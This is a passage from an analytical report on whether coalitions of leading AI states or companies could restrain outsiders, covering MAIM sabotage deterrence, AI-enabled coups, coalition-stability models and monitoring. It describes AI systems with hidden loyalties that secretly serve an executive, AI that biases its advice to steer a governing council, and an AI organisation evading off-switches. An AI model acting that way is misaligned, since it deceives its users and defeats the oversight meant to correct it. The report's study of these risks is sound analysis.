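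For example, two states might each lose 5 units a year without an agreement. Each would get 1 unit a year under the version it prefers and 0 under the version its rival prefers, so either agreement is much better than none. If they don't agree immediately, the average delay in Fearon's model is one year when they discount future benefits by 10% a year, and ten years when they discount them by only 1%. Governments that can offer compromises may settle sooner, so Fearon expects a long future to produce stalemates only in some cases.

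The early Cold War was arguably one of them. In 1955 the American Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not "cheaply" relinquish the bargaining power this gave it. An American government that expected its lead in AI to grow could reason the same way. A Chinese government that expected its chipmakers to catch up could also decide to wait.

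A deadline can help negotiators agree. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, they made the key concessions in 1967, just before the American government's authority to negotiate ran out. The approach of superintelligence might work as a deadline if both governments expected it at about the same time. But a ban on superintelligence would last long enough to make its terms worth fighting over, and it would lack the threat of retaliation that usually helps enforce agreements, since one successful breach could put the cheat out of reach.

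### Threatening sabotage instead

Some people who don't expect governments to agree on a halt propose that each government threaten to wreck the others' most dangerous projects. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. States would begin with espionage and covert sabotage. If those failed, they could move on to open cyberattacks and finally to physical attacks on data centres.

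*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a later essay by Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), argues that sabotage is feasible because frontier data centres are too large and hot to put underground easily, most AI companies have lax security, and the supply chains for advanced chips are fragile. An attacker could remain anonymous because MAIM would stop a project before it could succeed, rather than threaten revenge as nuclear deterrence does. The main trigger for sabotage would be fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems design their successors with almost no human involvement.

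Under this plan, either leader could sabotage an outsider's project alone, without anyone else's consent, although an outsider with good hackers could also sabotage the leaders' projects.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, warn that poor intelligence could lead a state to attack too early. They also doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone, since a state that gives up its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged. In an essay replying to several critics, Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a state determined to continue would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down, and that its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. That is a reasonable answer about delay, but the other states would still face a well-defended project and have to decide whether to start a war.

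Another critic, David Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft treaty for a halt, objects that autonomous research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that it would take months to years in most projections. They add that a threat can work without a precise trigger. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested that limit. But a foreign spy may struggle to tell when the research no longer depends on humans.

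*Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises the more basic difficulty that the threat only works if the governments involved already share certain beliefs about AI and about what their rivals will do, and there may always be someone who "doesn't get the word". A government that sees AI as an ordinary industry would treat an attack on its data centres like any other act of war. Sabotage therefore doesn't remove the need for rivals to recognise the same danger.

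Hendrycks and Khoja reply that much of this risk comes from the race itself, and that governments will be tempted to sabotage each other whether or not anyone writes down the rules. They hope that threats will push rivals towards inspections and eventually enforceable agreements. This is plausible, but inspections bring back Coe and Vaynman's problem in an especially bad form, because a saboteur needs the same knowledge of how a data centre works that an inspector does.

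*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) instead proposes making the United States more resilient, so that neither side expects reaching AGI first to bring an overwhelming and lasting advantage. In the moratorium model, this would reduce W. For equal rivals with σ at 0.1, reducing W from 1 to 0.7 halves the level of harm from a disaster at which a mutual pause becomes self-enforcing. It isn't clear how a country could prepare for weapons that nobody has invented yet, but a government that expected to survive coming second would have less reason to race or to bomb whoever was ahead.

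## The case that the coalition would be the greater danger

Some people would worry more if the leaders agreed to form a coalition, because it would consist of the people they consider most likely to seize power. Its members would be watching states and armed groups that mostly lack the means to take over a country, while nobody could watch the coalition itself.

In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview from August 2025, Forethought researcher Tom Davidson considers AI-enabled coups a bigger problem than AI-enabled bioterrorism, though he hasn't compared the two in depth. He argues that very few people want to kill everyone with an engineered disease, and every powerful person wants to stop them. But many people want more power, and some of them will be running governments or AI companies. The comparison applies less to a state outside the coalition, because its rulers may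 want power just as much, though such a state would first have to catch up.

### Why rulers have needed other people

Rulers depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate, as soldiers and officials have done in past coups. This dependence spreads some power through every society, including dictatorships. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, which Davidson wrote with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could end it.

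Davidson's account of how coups work comes from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Most soldiers don't want to fight their own side, so they support whoever they expect to win. A few battalions can therefore be enough if the rest of the army believes that everyone else has accepted the new rulers. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but established democracies hardly ever have one, because soldiers there expect each other to obey the law. Plotters also need people after they have won. In Ghana, a military government eventually handed power back because so much of society was unhappy with its rule.

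Forethought is concerned with AI that outperforms the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, hacking and planning, and that can control robots in place of soldiers. It estimates that by 2030 an AI company could run millions or even billions of copies of such a system. Someone who controlled enough copies could take over a government and then replace the officials and workers who objected. The new ruler could also replace the allies who had helped, so even they would lose their influence.

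### Loyal machines and exclusive access

The report identifies three risk factors, and the most visible is an AI workforce that is openly loyal to the head of an institution. A president might insist that military robots obey the commander-in-chief, and rivalry with another country could rush the armed forces into agreeing. Designers would also struggle to decide when a robot should refuse an order, because one that refuses too readily is useless in a war and one that accepts every order its commander calls legal will help with a coup. Davidson told AXRP that American law might currently allow robots that do whatever the president says, although he thinks this would violate the spirit of the Constitution. Perhaps only a tenth of the robots would need to be loyal if the rest did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

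An AI system could also have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve its users while secretly serving someone else. An executive of the company that built it would be the most likely to arrange this, though an official, an employee or a foreign government might also try. An army that bought such systems might not find out whom they served until a coup had begun. Researchers have already built AI systems that hide their aims, but in 2025 Forethought described this kind of deception as basic and easy to discover. It worries that a company far ahead of its auditors could build systems they don't understand.

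The remaining risk factor is exclusive access, in which a few people have much better AI than everyone else. If everyone had equally good AI, a small group would still find it hard to take over a country. But the number of leading developers could shrink as costs rise, and a developer that automates its research might leave the others behind. Access could also narrow inside a company, as executives restrict dangerous capabilities and replace human researchers with AI. Companies already use their models internally for months before releasing them, and once progress speeds up, a few months could mean an enormous gap in capability.

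Heads of state, company executives and senior officers would have different advantages. A head of state can demand loyalty openly, with lawyers and supporters to defend the demand, but has to get the AI from whoever built it. A chief executive already has the AI but would have to hide its loyalty for years while testing methods improved. The armed forces would also probably use hundreds of different systems, and Davidson thinks a company might find it impossible to control enough of them. Senior officers already command the weapons, and if they alone had the best hacking tools, they might be able to disable or take over the machines that other officers command.

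Davidson puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, a figure he calls "very made up". He imagines a couple of steps with a probability of around 40% each, such as an executive deciding to do something outrageous and the plan then working; two such steps would give 16%. His estimate is high for one of the world's oldest democracies, but it is too rough to establish that leaders are more dangerous than outsiders.

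A coup in a leading state would affect other countries. Davidson doubts that the United States would try to dominate the world as long as power inside it remains divided. Some of its political factions value trade and allies, and its companies compete to sell AI abroad, which keeps prices down. A dictator could end that competition, overcharge foreign customers and pursue a more aggressive foreign policy. Davidson also thinks the rulers of autocracies such as China and Russia are worryingly likely to use AI to remove the remaining limits on their power. If the United States and China led a coalition, China's government would therefore bring few internal checks to it, and the US government might lose the checks it has.

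### How keeping outsiders out concentrates power

A coalition that keeps dangerous AI away from outsiders also reduces the number of people who could stop its own members. Anthropic faced a small version of this problem with Mythos, a model that is very good at finding security flaws. The company withheld the model from the public but gave early access to selected organisations, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, so they could repair their systems. This was a sensible precaution, but it let one company decide who could prepare for attacks that exploit such flaws.

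Governments might go further and merge AI development into one secure project, to keep the technology from terrorists and rival states. Forethought expects the merger to make a coup more likely. People outside the project wouldn't know enough to check its systems for hidden loyalties, and without competitors it would have little reason to share its best models. The armed forces would also depend on one supplier, so a single hidden loyalty or security flaw could affect all their automated weapons.

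The project's lead could also grow while the coalition was protecting it. *AI-Enabled Coups* warns that a developer with a large enough lead could extend it by buying up chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors or sabotaging them. Even without such tactics, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out, a small lead can compound when everyone follows the same path of accelerating growth. Suppose one economy is a year ahead of another, and each takes four years to double, then two years, then one, then six months, and so on. By the end of its first doubling, the leader is 19% larger than the follower. After seven years it is twice as large, and nine months later it is almost five times as large. If every doubling took four years, the gap would stay at 19%.

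There are good reasons to centralise AI development anyway. A developer without competitors has less pressure to neglect safety, and one project is easier to protect from theft than several. 80,000 Hours adds that great powers would no longer fight each other if a single country held all the power, but that the struggle to become that country might make leaders take greater risks. Davidson thinks a carefully designed central project could be safer than the situation in 2025, when AI companies and the governments that might make demands of them faced very few constraints, but he would still prefer several competing projects under strict regulation. This suggests that a coalition could restrain outsiders without merging its members' AI programmes, although some of the competition it was meant to reduce would then remain.

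### Power without a coup

Power could also end up in very few hands without anyone staging a coup. Hadshar makes this argument in 80,000 Hours's survey and in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, recorded in December 2025. Governments have a selfish reason to look after their citizens, because citizens pay taxes and can go on strike. If AI did most of the work and AI companies paid most of the taxes, governments would lose that reason, much as some governments that live on oil revenue have become less accountable. Citizens might also find it hard to see what was happening, because they would need AI to keep up with events and the companies supplying it could bias its advice.

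Hadshar illustrates this with an invented coalition. In 2029 the American government fears that China will overtake it and puts the country's AI projects under a council of officials and company executives. One company, Apex, gets three of the nine seats and supplies the AI that advises the council. Apex later wants to merge with another company, which would give the new firm 60% of the computing power behind American AI. The president proposes blocking the merger, but the council's models predict that this would lead to economic collapse and a Chinese victory, and the proposal fails. By 2035 the executives of the two companies could seize control of the council, but they don't need to because their AI already steers its decisions.

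Elections could continue throughout. Hadshar described to Qureshi a United States in which political parties use biased AI to pick their candidates, who then compete to offer voters larger handouts, while a small group decides foreign policy and what to invest in. Most voters would be getting richer and might not object. Some of today's elites could also accept more wealth in exchange for less power.

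Power may well remain more widely spread than in these scenarios. AI could be less useful for persuasion or research than they assume, and competition could give most people access to similar models. But people who hold power now, including voters, may not notice in time that they are losing it, because the early stages of a permanent shift in power could look much like ordinary lobbying.

### Whether the members would check each other

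Supporters of a coalition can reply that several leaders would restrain one another. Davidson told AXRP that he knew of no arms manufacturer that had used its own weapons to take over its country. The soldiers who operate the weapons are committed to the law, and several manufacturers would have to conspire to seize power. AI could remove the need for soldiers, but armies could still buy from more than one supplier. Two AI companies could check each other's systems for hidden loyalties, and one company's AI could control a robot while the other's could shut it down.

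Suppose there is a one in ten chance that a given company's systems have a hidden loyalty. If an army uses systems from two companies, and each company's systems can stop the other's, a plot succeeds only if both are compromised. The chance of that is one in a hundred, provided the companies act independently. If their chief executives were plotting together, so that either both companies' systems were compromised or neither's were, the chance would be one in ten again.

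Leaders who form a coalition will become less independent of each other. They will hold private meetings, share intelligence and learn to act together in secret, all of which would also help them collude against everyone else. Forethought's remedies mostly assume that a small group within a democracy is trying to seize power while other powerful people resist. The table shows how these remedies might work in a coalition.

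| Remedy | If one member tries to seize power | If the members collude |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing access to the best AI | Other members can use it to resist | Helps only if people outside the coalition have access |
| Audits for hidden loyalties | Members can audit each other | Helps only if outside auditors can understand the systems |
| Rules that AI systems must follow | Other members can insist on them | Members can change the rules, but others may notice |
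| Separate overseers, such as courts and legislatures | They can ask the other members for help | They can object and inform the public, but may be unable to enforce anything |

Sharing AI with outsiders conflicts with the coalition's purpose, though less than it may seem. Forethought proposes keeping weapons research within a small circle supervised by several government bodies. Hacking tools would go first to people who protect critical systems. AI that is good at political strategy could go to the public or, if that was too risky, at least to company staff, auditors, all political parties and foreign governments. Outsiders might then be able to recognise an attempt to seize power without getting the means to make one. But the members could cut outsiders off if the AI ran on the members' computers.

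Outside audits of the coalition would become less reliable as it succeeded. If it kept everyone else's AI years behind its own, outsiders could not examine its systems properly. A coalition that wanted outsiders to trust it would have to let some of them keep up, at least in their ability to inspect AI.

Rules might survive some collusion if they are already built into how AI systems behave. *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends that AI obey the law and refuse to help anyone create hidden loyalties, and that no one person command enough military AI to stage a coup. On a Future of Life Institute podcast, Davidson adds that AI systems should report suspicious activity to several powerful people. Coalition members who wanted to break these rules would first have to change the systems, and someone might notice. But governments can also change the laws that the systems are supposed to obey.

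It is also unclear what obeying the law should mean in a constitutional crisis. Davidson suggests that AI could predict how the Supreme Court would rule if its judges were acting in good faith. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, points out that the United States began by illegally breaking away from Britain. Davidson agrees that AI that follows the law too strictly could prevent justified changes of government as well as coups.

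Legislatures, courts and allied governments are more independent, but the coalition could still work around them. For example, a government can't change an AI company's terms of service on its own, but if both belong to the coalition, they can agree to change them. Stronger oversight through government control of AI companies makes it harder for a company executive to seize power, but may make it easier for a government official to do so.

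These remedies could still help against people able to defeat them with enough effort. Forethought expects many would-be usurpers to be opportunists who would act only if they had an easy chance. Each additional person they need help from might refuse or tell someone. For the same reason, a coalition becomes more dangerous as it replaces its soldiers, inspectors and officials with AI, even if its membership and rules stay the same.

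### Multi-sovereign deterrence

Another way to restrain a coalition is to let outsiders join it and give them the power to stop it. Multi-sovereign deterrence, a proposal that builds on MAIM, would do this through an international organisation open to any country. It would gather most of the world's advanced AI chips at a few remote sites and develop AI there. Members could use the AI for approved purposes, under supervision. France, Britain and other European countries might start the organisation, and the United States and China would ideally join later.

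The organisation would control an enormous amount of computing power, so its members would have several ways to restrain it. It would be allowed to use its most advanced AI only for limited purposes, such as safety research and defence. A large enough minority of members could halt development against its wishes, and perhaps 30% of them could switch off its chips remotely. If that failed, a state with the means could attack the sites housing the chips, which would be far from cities for this reason. A parliament could also dismiss the executive, as it could in the European Coal and Steel Community, the forerunner of the European Union. Once the situation had stabilised, the organisation would return more of the computing power to its members, in shares that took account of population and need.

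If the organisation had 30 members, any nine could switch off the chips, so a group that wanted to protect a dangerous project would need at least 22 members. If doing so took a majority of 16, a group of 15 could protect the project. Under the draft treaty for a halt, by contrast, either the United States or China could block the Executive Council on its own, though any member could still attack a dangerous project.

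But a low threshold is easy to abuse. Nine countries could threaten to switch off everyone's AI over a trade dispute, and a rich state could pay a few of them to do so or to refrain. A higher threshold would make this harder but would also make it easier for members to protect each other. The off-switches might also fail, since an organisation with the world's best AI would be well placed to get around them. Members would then have to rely on military strikes, which few of them could carry out and which a nuclear-armed host country might treat as an act of war.

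Hadshar is wary of bringing all AI development into a single international institution. She told Qureshi that she and the philosopher Will MacAskill prefer something like Intelsat, an organisation through which many countries shared communications satellites. An international body would set the terms and contract with several competing developers. Experts would remain independent and could check each other's systems, but the developers would still have some incentive to cut corners.

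Multi-sovereign deterrence also requires the United States and China to give up control of their most valuable technology. To persuade them, France and Britain would warn that they regarded certain advances outside the organisation as threats to their security. They would respond first with trade restrictions, then escalate as under MAIM, with missile strikes on data centres as a last resort. Their nuclear weapons are supposed to deter retaliation. The plan might give smaller countries a real say in how the strongest use AI, but it could require France and Britain to threaten a nuclear-armed ally before the organisation had any power to restrain them.

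## Whether the members would turn on one another

Even if a coalition kept every outsider from power, each member could still gain by getting rid of the others. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin quote the economist Gordon Tullock, who expected a junta, a small group that rules after a coup, to shrink as its members plotted against each other until one man was left. If coalitions of leading states or companies shrank in the same way, a pact to prevent a seizure of power would only delay it.

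*Coalition Formation in Political Games* (2006), published as *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008), presents a model in which members can remove one another from a coalition. The removals may stop early or never begin, because members foresee that if they help remove a partner, they may be removed next.

### Who can remove whom

The model describes politics without a court or police force that could hold anyone to a promise. Everyone knows how much power each actor has. A subgroup can remove the rest of the group if it holds more than a share α of the group's total power, where α is at least one half and less than one. Those who are removed get nothing and never come back. The survivors divide the prize in proportion to their power.

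After some members remove the others, the same rule applies to the smaller group that remains. So a coalition lasts if no smaller group within it could both remove the other members and last itself. We can work out which coalitions last by starting with a single actor, which always lasts because nobody is left to remove it. From that we can tell which pairs last, then which groups of three, and so on.

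Suppose α is two-thirds and there are three actors.

| Powers | Power needed to remove the rest | Who has it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 4 and 3 | More than 8 | 5 and 4 together | The two strongest exclude the third |
| 9, 4 and 3 | More than 10.7 | 9 with either of the others | All three stay |
| 15, 4 and 3 | More than 14.7 | 15 alone | The strongest rules alone |

In the first case, the two strongest actors have 9 of the 12 units of power. Once the third is gone, neither can remove the other, because that would take more than 6 units and neither has that many. Both gain from excluding the third. The first actor's share of the prize rises from 42% to 56%, and the second's from 33% to 44%.

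In the second case, the first two actors could also exclude the third. They would then have 13 units between them, and the first could remove the second, since that would take more than 8.7 units and it has 9. The second actor therefore refuses to help. The third refuses to join the first against the second for the same reason. Each weaker actor's presence protects the other, even if they dislike each other.

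This gives reason to doubt that leaders will unite against outsiders. In the report's opening case, the weaker of the two leading states might conclude that it needs the third state as a counterweight. It could then quietly obstruct the sanctions or warn the third state of an attack. It would understand the danger and hate to see the third state win, but it would be more afraid of being left alone with its partner.

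But most restraint is milder than the removal in the model. A state that loses access to advanced chips still has an army, trading partners and perhaps nuclear weapons, so it can act as a counterweight to the stronger leader. The weaker leader therefore has less reason to object to export controls than to an attack that would leave the third state helpless.

### How unequal two partners can be

Suppose a coalition has two members, the stronger with power S and the weaker with power W. The stronger can remove the weaker if S > α × (S + W), which rearranges to S > W × α/(1 − α). So the pair lasts only while the stronger member has at most α/(1 − α) times the power of the weaker.

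| Share needed to remove the rest (α) | Most that the stronger can have, relative to the weaker |
|---|---|
| 1/2 | Equal power |
| 2/3 | 2 times |
| 3/4 | 3 times |
| 9/10 | 9 times |

The share α represents how hard it is to remove a partner who resists. Nuclear weapons probably push it close to one, because even a much weaker state could do terrible damage before it lost. AI that could find submarines or disable missiles would lower it. Two states with powers of 5 and 4 are safe from each other as long as α is at least 0.56. If a new weapon lowered α to 0.55, the stronger state could remove the weaker one, even though their relative power had not changed.

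Unequal growth can have the same effect. The model keeps everyone's power constant, but suppose that the state with 5 units doubles its power every year and its partner, with 4, doubles every eighteen months. After a little over two years, the stronger state has more than twice its partner's power, which is enough to overpower it if α is two-thirds. The partner might have agreed to exclude a third state at the start, when the pair looked safe, but would later need that state's help. If it foresaw this, it would refuse to exclude the third state in the first place.

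When a bare majority of power is enough to remove the other members, a two-member coalition lasts only if both are exactly equal, which hardly ever happens. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore expect three-person juntas to be more common than two-person ones. This is a reason to doubt that a coalition run by the United States and China alone would last, unless removing either of them stays very difficult.

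### When the weaker members remove the strongest

Weaker members can sometimes combine to remove the strongest. Suppose α is one half and four actors have powers of 10, 5, 4 and 3. The total is 22, so a subgroup needs more than 11 to remove the others. The three weaker actors have 12 together, which is enough to remove the strongest.

They can also trust each other afterwards. Any two of the remaining three could remove the third, but no two are equally strong, so the stronger of the pair would then remove the weaker. The weaker one therefore refuses to join. The actor with 10 can't save itself by offering one or two of the others a better deal, because they couldn't rely on its offer. It would hold a majority in any such coalition and could drop its allies at once.

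A still stronger actor would change the outcome. If someone with 20 units joins, the total is 42 and a subgroup needs more than 21. The four weaker actors have 22 between them, but the one with 10 won't help remove the newcomer because the other three would remove it next, so all five stay. Acemoglu and colleagues use these powers to illustrate Stalin's inner circle, where three weaker members brought down Lavrentiy Beria soon after Stalin died.

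Adding members can also make a stable group unstable. With nearly equal powers and α at one half, a group of three is stable. If it admits a fourth, any three members can remove the other one and then stay together. Groups of five and six are also unstable, and the next stable size is seven. These numbers don't apply directly to treaty membership, but the argument behind them is sound. Whether a newcomer makes a coalition safer depends on which smaller groups could survive without the rest.

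*Too Big to Prevail* reports laboratory evidence that when coalition members can renegotiate how the prize is divided after the coalition has formed, a player who is "too strong" can do worse because others expect that player to demand more later. A company with by far the best AI could likewise have trouble finding partners, even if it offered generous terms.

An AI leader in the position of the actor with 10 would have good reason to hurry, because it could rule alone if it grew to just over 12 while the others did not grow. The others would have reason to act before then. So a coalition can be unstable even when every member would have preferred to leave things as they were.

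All this requires people to think several moves ahead, and they often don't. At the University of Hawaii, 132 students played a version of the game for money. The players had powers of 45, 35 and 20, and excluding someone took a bare majority. The theory predicts that all three will stay together, but in the first few rounds at least half the games ended with one player taking everything. The weakest player accepted about half of the offers to form a pair, and often lost everything to the new partner. Players learned, and the proportion of games in which all three stayed together rose from about 30% to 40%. Governments have advisers and more time to think, but they may face such a choice only once.

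### When later punishment keeps members loyal

Fearon grants that states have a reason to keep their agreements when they expect to deal with each other for years. Economists use repeated games, in which the same players face the same choice year after year, to work out how strong that reason is.

For example, suppose two states each get 3 a year while they both keep a pact. A state that cheats gets 5 in the first year, but its partner then stops cooperating and both get 1 a year from then on. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of one unit that arrives next year. Keeping the pact is worth 3/(1 − δ), and cheating is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Keeping it is at least as good when

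δ ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 1/2.

A member will keep the pact only if δ, the value it places on next year's benefits relative to this year's, is at least the gain from cheating once divided by the difference between the cheat's payoff and the payoff under punishment. A government that values next year's benefits at 90% of this year's would keep the pact easily, but one that expects to lose office within months might not.

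Slow detection makes loyalty harder to sustain. If cheating goes undetected for two years, δ must be at least 0.71 for members to stay loyal, and if it goes undetected for five, at least 0.87. Doubt about whether the pact will last another year has a similar effect. If a government has a discount factor of 0.95 but sees an even chance that someone will end the contest within a year, it should act as though δ were about 0.48. That is too low to sustain this pact, even with immediate detection.

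But this calculation assumes that the victim can still retaliate. If cheating instead wins permanently, the cheat gets 5 every year, for a total of 5/(1 − δ), compared with 3/(1 − δ) for staying loyal, so cheating is better whatever the value of δ. If betrayal might fail, the choice depends on the odds of success but still not on δ. For example, when success brings 10 a year forever and failure brings nothing, a member should betray its partners if it has more than a 30% chance of success.

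Patience can even make an attack more likely. Suppose the attempt has an even chance of success but brings an initial loss of 20, perhaps from sanctions or destroyed equipment. The attempt is then worthwhile only if δ is above 0.9. A ruler who plans for the next century would therefore attack partners whom a ruler thinking only about the next few years would leave alone.

Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000) argue in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information* that two sides may go to war even when they understand each other perfectly, because winning today brings a compounding advantage. A peaceful settlement divides what is available now but gives up the chance of a permanent lead.

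*Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2009) tested the idea on 72 people in a laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles. Two players competed for 100 points a round, and each had to spend 30 points, which represented spending on weapons or lawyers. If both chose to settle, they split the 100 points and kept 20 each after that expense. If either chose conflict, the fight destroyed 30 points and a random draw picked the winner. The loser was eliminated, while the winner collected all 100 points in every later round and no longer had to spend any on weapons.

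| Chance of another round | Average payoff from settling | Average payoff from conflict | Players who chose conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 5 | 27% |
| 50% | 40 | 55 | 63% |
| 75% | 80 | 155 | 66% |

Conflict has the higher average payoff once the chance of another round is above one in three. Because one player was enough to start a conflict, conflict occurred in 49% of pairings when the game was certain to end after one round, and in 92% when the chance of another round was 75%. Raising that chance from 50% to 75% made little difference to what people chose, and in two of the three sessions they chose conflict slightly less often at 75%. The evidence is much stronger that people chose conflict more often when another round was possible than when it was not.

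The experiment used students playing for about $30, with no lives at stake, so its results may not carry over to governments. It also left out the possibility of a disaster that hurts both sides, which made restraint worthwhile in the earlier table of race payoffs. Someone who might lose control of the AI needed to betray a partner has more to fear than someone who might lose a coin toss. Still, the results count against the idea that leaders will stay loyal because they care about the long term. That reasoning holds when betrayal brings a temporary advantage, but when the advantage would be decisive and permanent, caring about the long term becomes the reason to betray.

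The risk of members turning on one another becomes more urgent as the coalition nears victory over the outsiders. McBride and Skaperdas point out that the Allies were competing with one another for position before they had beaten Germany and Japan. The members of a coalition against an AI project could likewise spend its last months preparing to compete with one another afterward.

### Agreeing on what counts as a violation

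A member strong enough to cheat one partner may still be too weak to withstand all of its partners acting together. Whether they act together depends partly on whether they agree that it has cheated.

Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law*, treats controlling a ruler as a coordination problem. Suppose a ruler takes 3 units from one group of citizens, and any group that resists loses 1 unit by doing so. If that group and another both resist, the ruler falls. If only one resists, it loses its unit and achieves nothing. The second group has not been harmed, and the ruler may offer it a share of what he took from the first. It has a reason to help only if it expects to be a target later and thinks the first group would then help it. Even if both groups want to cooperate, they may disagree about which acts are serious enough to justify resisting.

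Weingast's remedy is for both groups to agree in advance on a limit to the ruler's power, so that each knows when the other will resist. A ruler who also knows this will respect the limit out of self-interest, which makes it self-enforcing. His historical example is England's Glorious Revolution of 1688. The Crown had moved against the Whigs with the support of their rivals, the Tories. When James II threatened the Tories as well, the two parties joined to remove him, and the settlement that followed spelled out what a monarch could not do.

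For an AI coalition, a promise to "develop AI responsibly" would be useless for this purpose, since members could argue for months about whether someone had broken it. The draft treaty for a halt sets much clearer limits, such as a ban on training runs above 10^24 operations. Such limits can work even if they are arbitrary, as long as everyone knows what they are. Members could also agree that keeping inspectors out of a declared data centre for more than 48 hours breaks the agreement, whatever the excuse.

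A member could exceed a fixed limit by 2% and dare the others to start a crisis over it. The coalition would also have to lower the number of permitted operations as training methods improve, and each revision would give members another chance to disagree. The members would probably do best to agree on small, automatic penalties for small breaches and save joint action for a few breaches that nobody could mistake for accidents.

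The remedy also assumes that someone enforces the limits, though this needn't be a central authority. *What is Law?* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2011) models a legal order that relies entirely on decentralised enforcement, as human societies did before there were nation states. Great powers are in a similar position. But decentralised enforcement requires enough members. If the coalition consists of two states and one cheats, the victim has nobody to coordinate with, and a clear definition of cheating only helps it recognise the breach.

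More members would give the victim possible allies, but each might wait for another to confront the strongest member. Weingast's argument therefore suggests a coalition with at least three members strong enough to affect the outcome, but few enough that each knows its help is necessary.

### When a member's moves are hidden

In the cases discussed so far, members knew when a partner was cheating. Often, though, they would have to guess from signs such as a purchase of chips or a group of researchers who have stopped publishing.

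Svolik, in *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes*, studies the same difficulty inside dictatorships. A dictator shares power with his allies but can use his position to gain more at their expense. They try to deter him by threatening a coup. Because they can't observe everything he does, they have to act on imperfect signs, and a coup is dangerous for them too. If they wait too long, he may become strong enough that their threat no longer deters him. Svolik calls a dictatorship "contested" while the allies can still threaten the ruler, and "established" once they can't.

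Coalition members may be tempted to wait when the strongest among them seems to be grabbing extra power, because most warnings could be false. Suppose, as an invented example, that the strongest member attempts this in ten years out of a hundred. Its partners see warning signs in eight of those ten years, but also in 18 of the 90 years when it makes no attempt. Since 18 of the 26 warnings would be false, partners who broke up the coalition at every warning would usually be punishing an innocent member. If they ignored the warnings, they would let the real attempts succeed.

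Better information would make a threat to act on warnings much more believable. If an inspection system reduced the false warnings from 18 to 2, eight warnings out of ten would be real. Boix and Svolik (2009) think that politburos, governing councils and legislatures provide this kind of information in dictatorships. When a ruler and his allies meet regularly under rules they respect, each can see better what the others are doing, so misunderstandings are less likely to end in a coup.

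A ruler may want a court or council that can bring him down. In *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (2008), the economist Roger Myerson points out that supporters who help someone win power can't be sure he will reward them afterwards. A leader who deals with each of them separately could cheat one without alarming the rest. If they sit together in a court or council, they can judge how he treats each of them and withdraw their support together if he cheats anyone. Giving them this power makes his promises credible, which helps him recruit supporters.

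The leading AI power could use the same method by giving its partners standing access to its data centres, or the means to switch off some of its chips. They would then be more willing to help it restrain outsiders. The leader would give up some freedom, but if others are too afraid to join it, it may not be able to restrain anyone.

But Boix and Svolik find that councils help only while a ruler's allies could credibly rebel. When the balance of power shifts strongly towards the ruler, he abandons the councils. Inspections in an AI coalition would therefore need to begin while the members were still equal enough in power to act on what the inspectors found.

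### Conditions for a lasting coalition

These arguments give a coalition of leaders the best chance of lasting under five conditions:

1. No subgroup is both able to remove the rest and able to stay together afterwards. In a coalition of two, this means that the stronger has no more than α/(1 − α) times the power of the weaker.
2. Members expect this to remain true. Slow or evenly matched growth helps, and so does a limit on everyone's AI development.
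3. A member that cheats gains only for a while, and the others can catch and punish it quickly enough to make cheating a bad bargain.
4. Members have agreed on a few obvious violations, and those who weren't harmed would still join in the response.
5. Each member can see enough of what the others are doing to tell a real grab for power from a false alarm.

The United States and China probably meet the first condition today because of their nuclear weapons, whatever the gap between their AI systems. The second condition is doubtful, because a coalition that restrains only outsiders does nothing to keep its members' growth even. A pact that also binds its members does better on the second and third conditions, but it makes secret cheating more tempting and so depends more heavily on the fifth.

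How much weight the first condition deserves depends on three assumptions in the model by Acemoglu and colleagues. One is that everyone knows how much power everyone else has. This is hard to know with armies, and harder with AI systems that a developer can improve in private. Take the actors with powers of 9, 4 and 3 again, with α at two-thirds. If the second actor believed that the first had a power of only 7, it would help the first exclude the third, expecting the remaining pair to last, and the first would then remove it. But uncertainty could also make a strong actor too nervous to attack.

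The model also rules out binding promises. *Does the grand coalition form?* (2026) assumes the opposite, that actors who have signed an agreement behave as a single player with "no internal politics" and never reopen the division of the gains. The paper concedes that allowing members to renegotiate would probably change its results on whether everyone eventually joins. Real pacts lie between the two, and even a partial commitment can matter. If the actor with 9 units could permanently give up one of them, it would have exactly twice the power of the second actor, which could then safely help it exclude the third. Giving up the unit would therefore benefit the first actor, although great powers rarely weaken themselves to reassure a partner.

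The assumption that removal is permanent matters most. Defeated states usually recover, and a founder who loses one company can start another. If victims can come back, they may punish the members who betrayed them, which makes betrayal riskier. The danger of members turning on each other is therefore fairly small if AI gives only temporary advantages, but much larger if it can give a decisive strategic advantage, because the first member to get one would no longer need the others.

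## Nuclear weapons: rivals who cooperated to exclude others

The closest precedent for a coalition of rival leaders is the effort by the United States and the Soviet Union to keep everyone else from getting nuclear weapons. They cooperated during the Cold War, when neither trusted the other, and both kept their own weapons. An earlier, much more ambitious plan that would have restricted them too had failed.

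### From the Baruch Plan to the treaty of 1968

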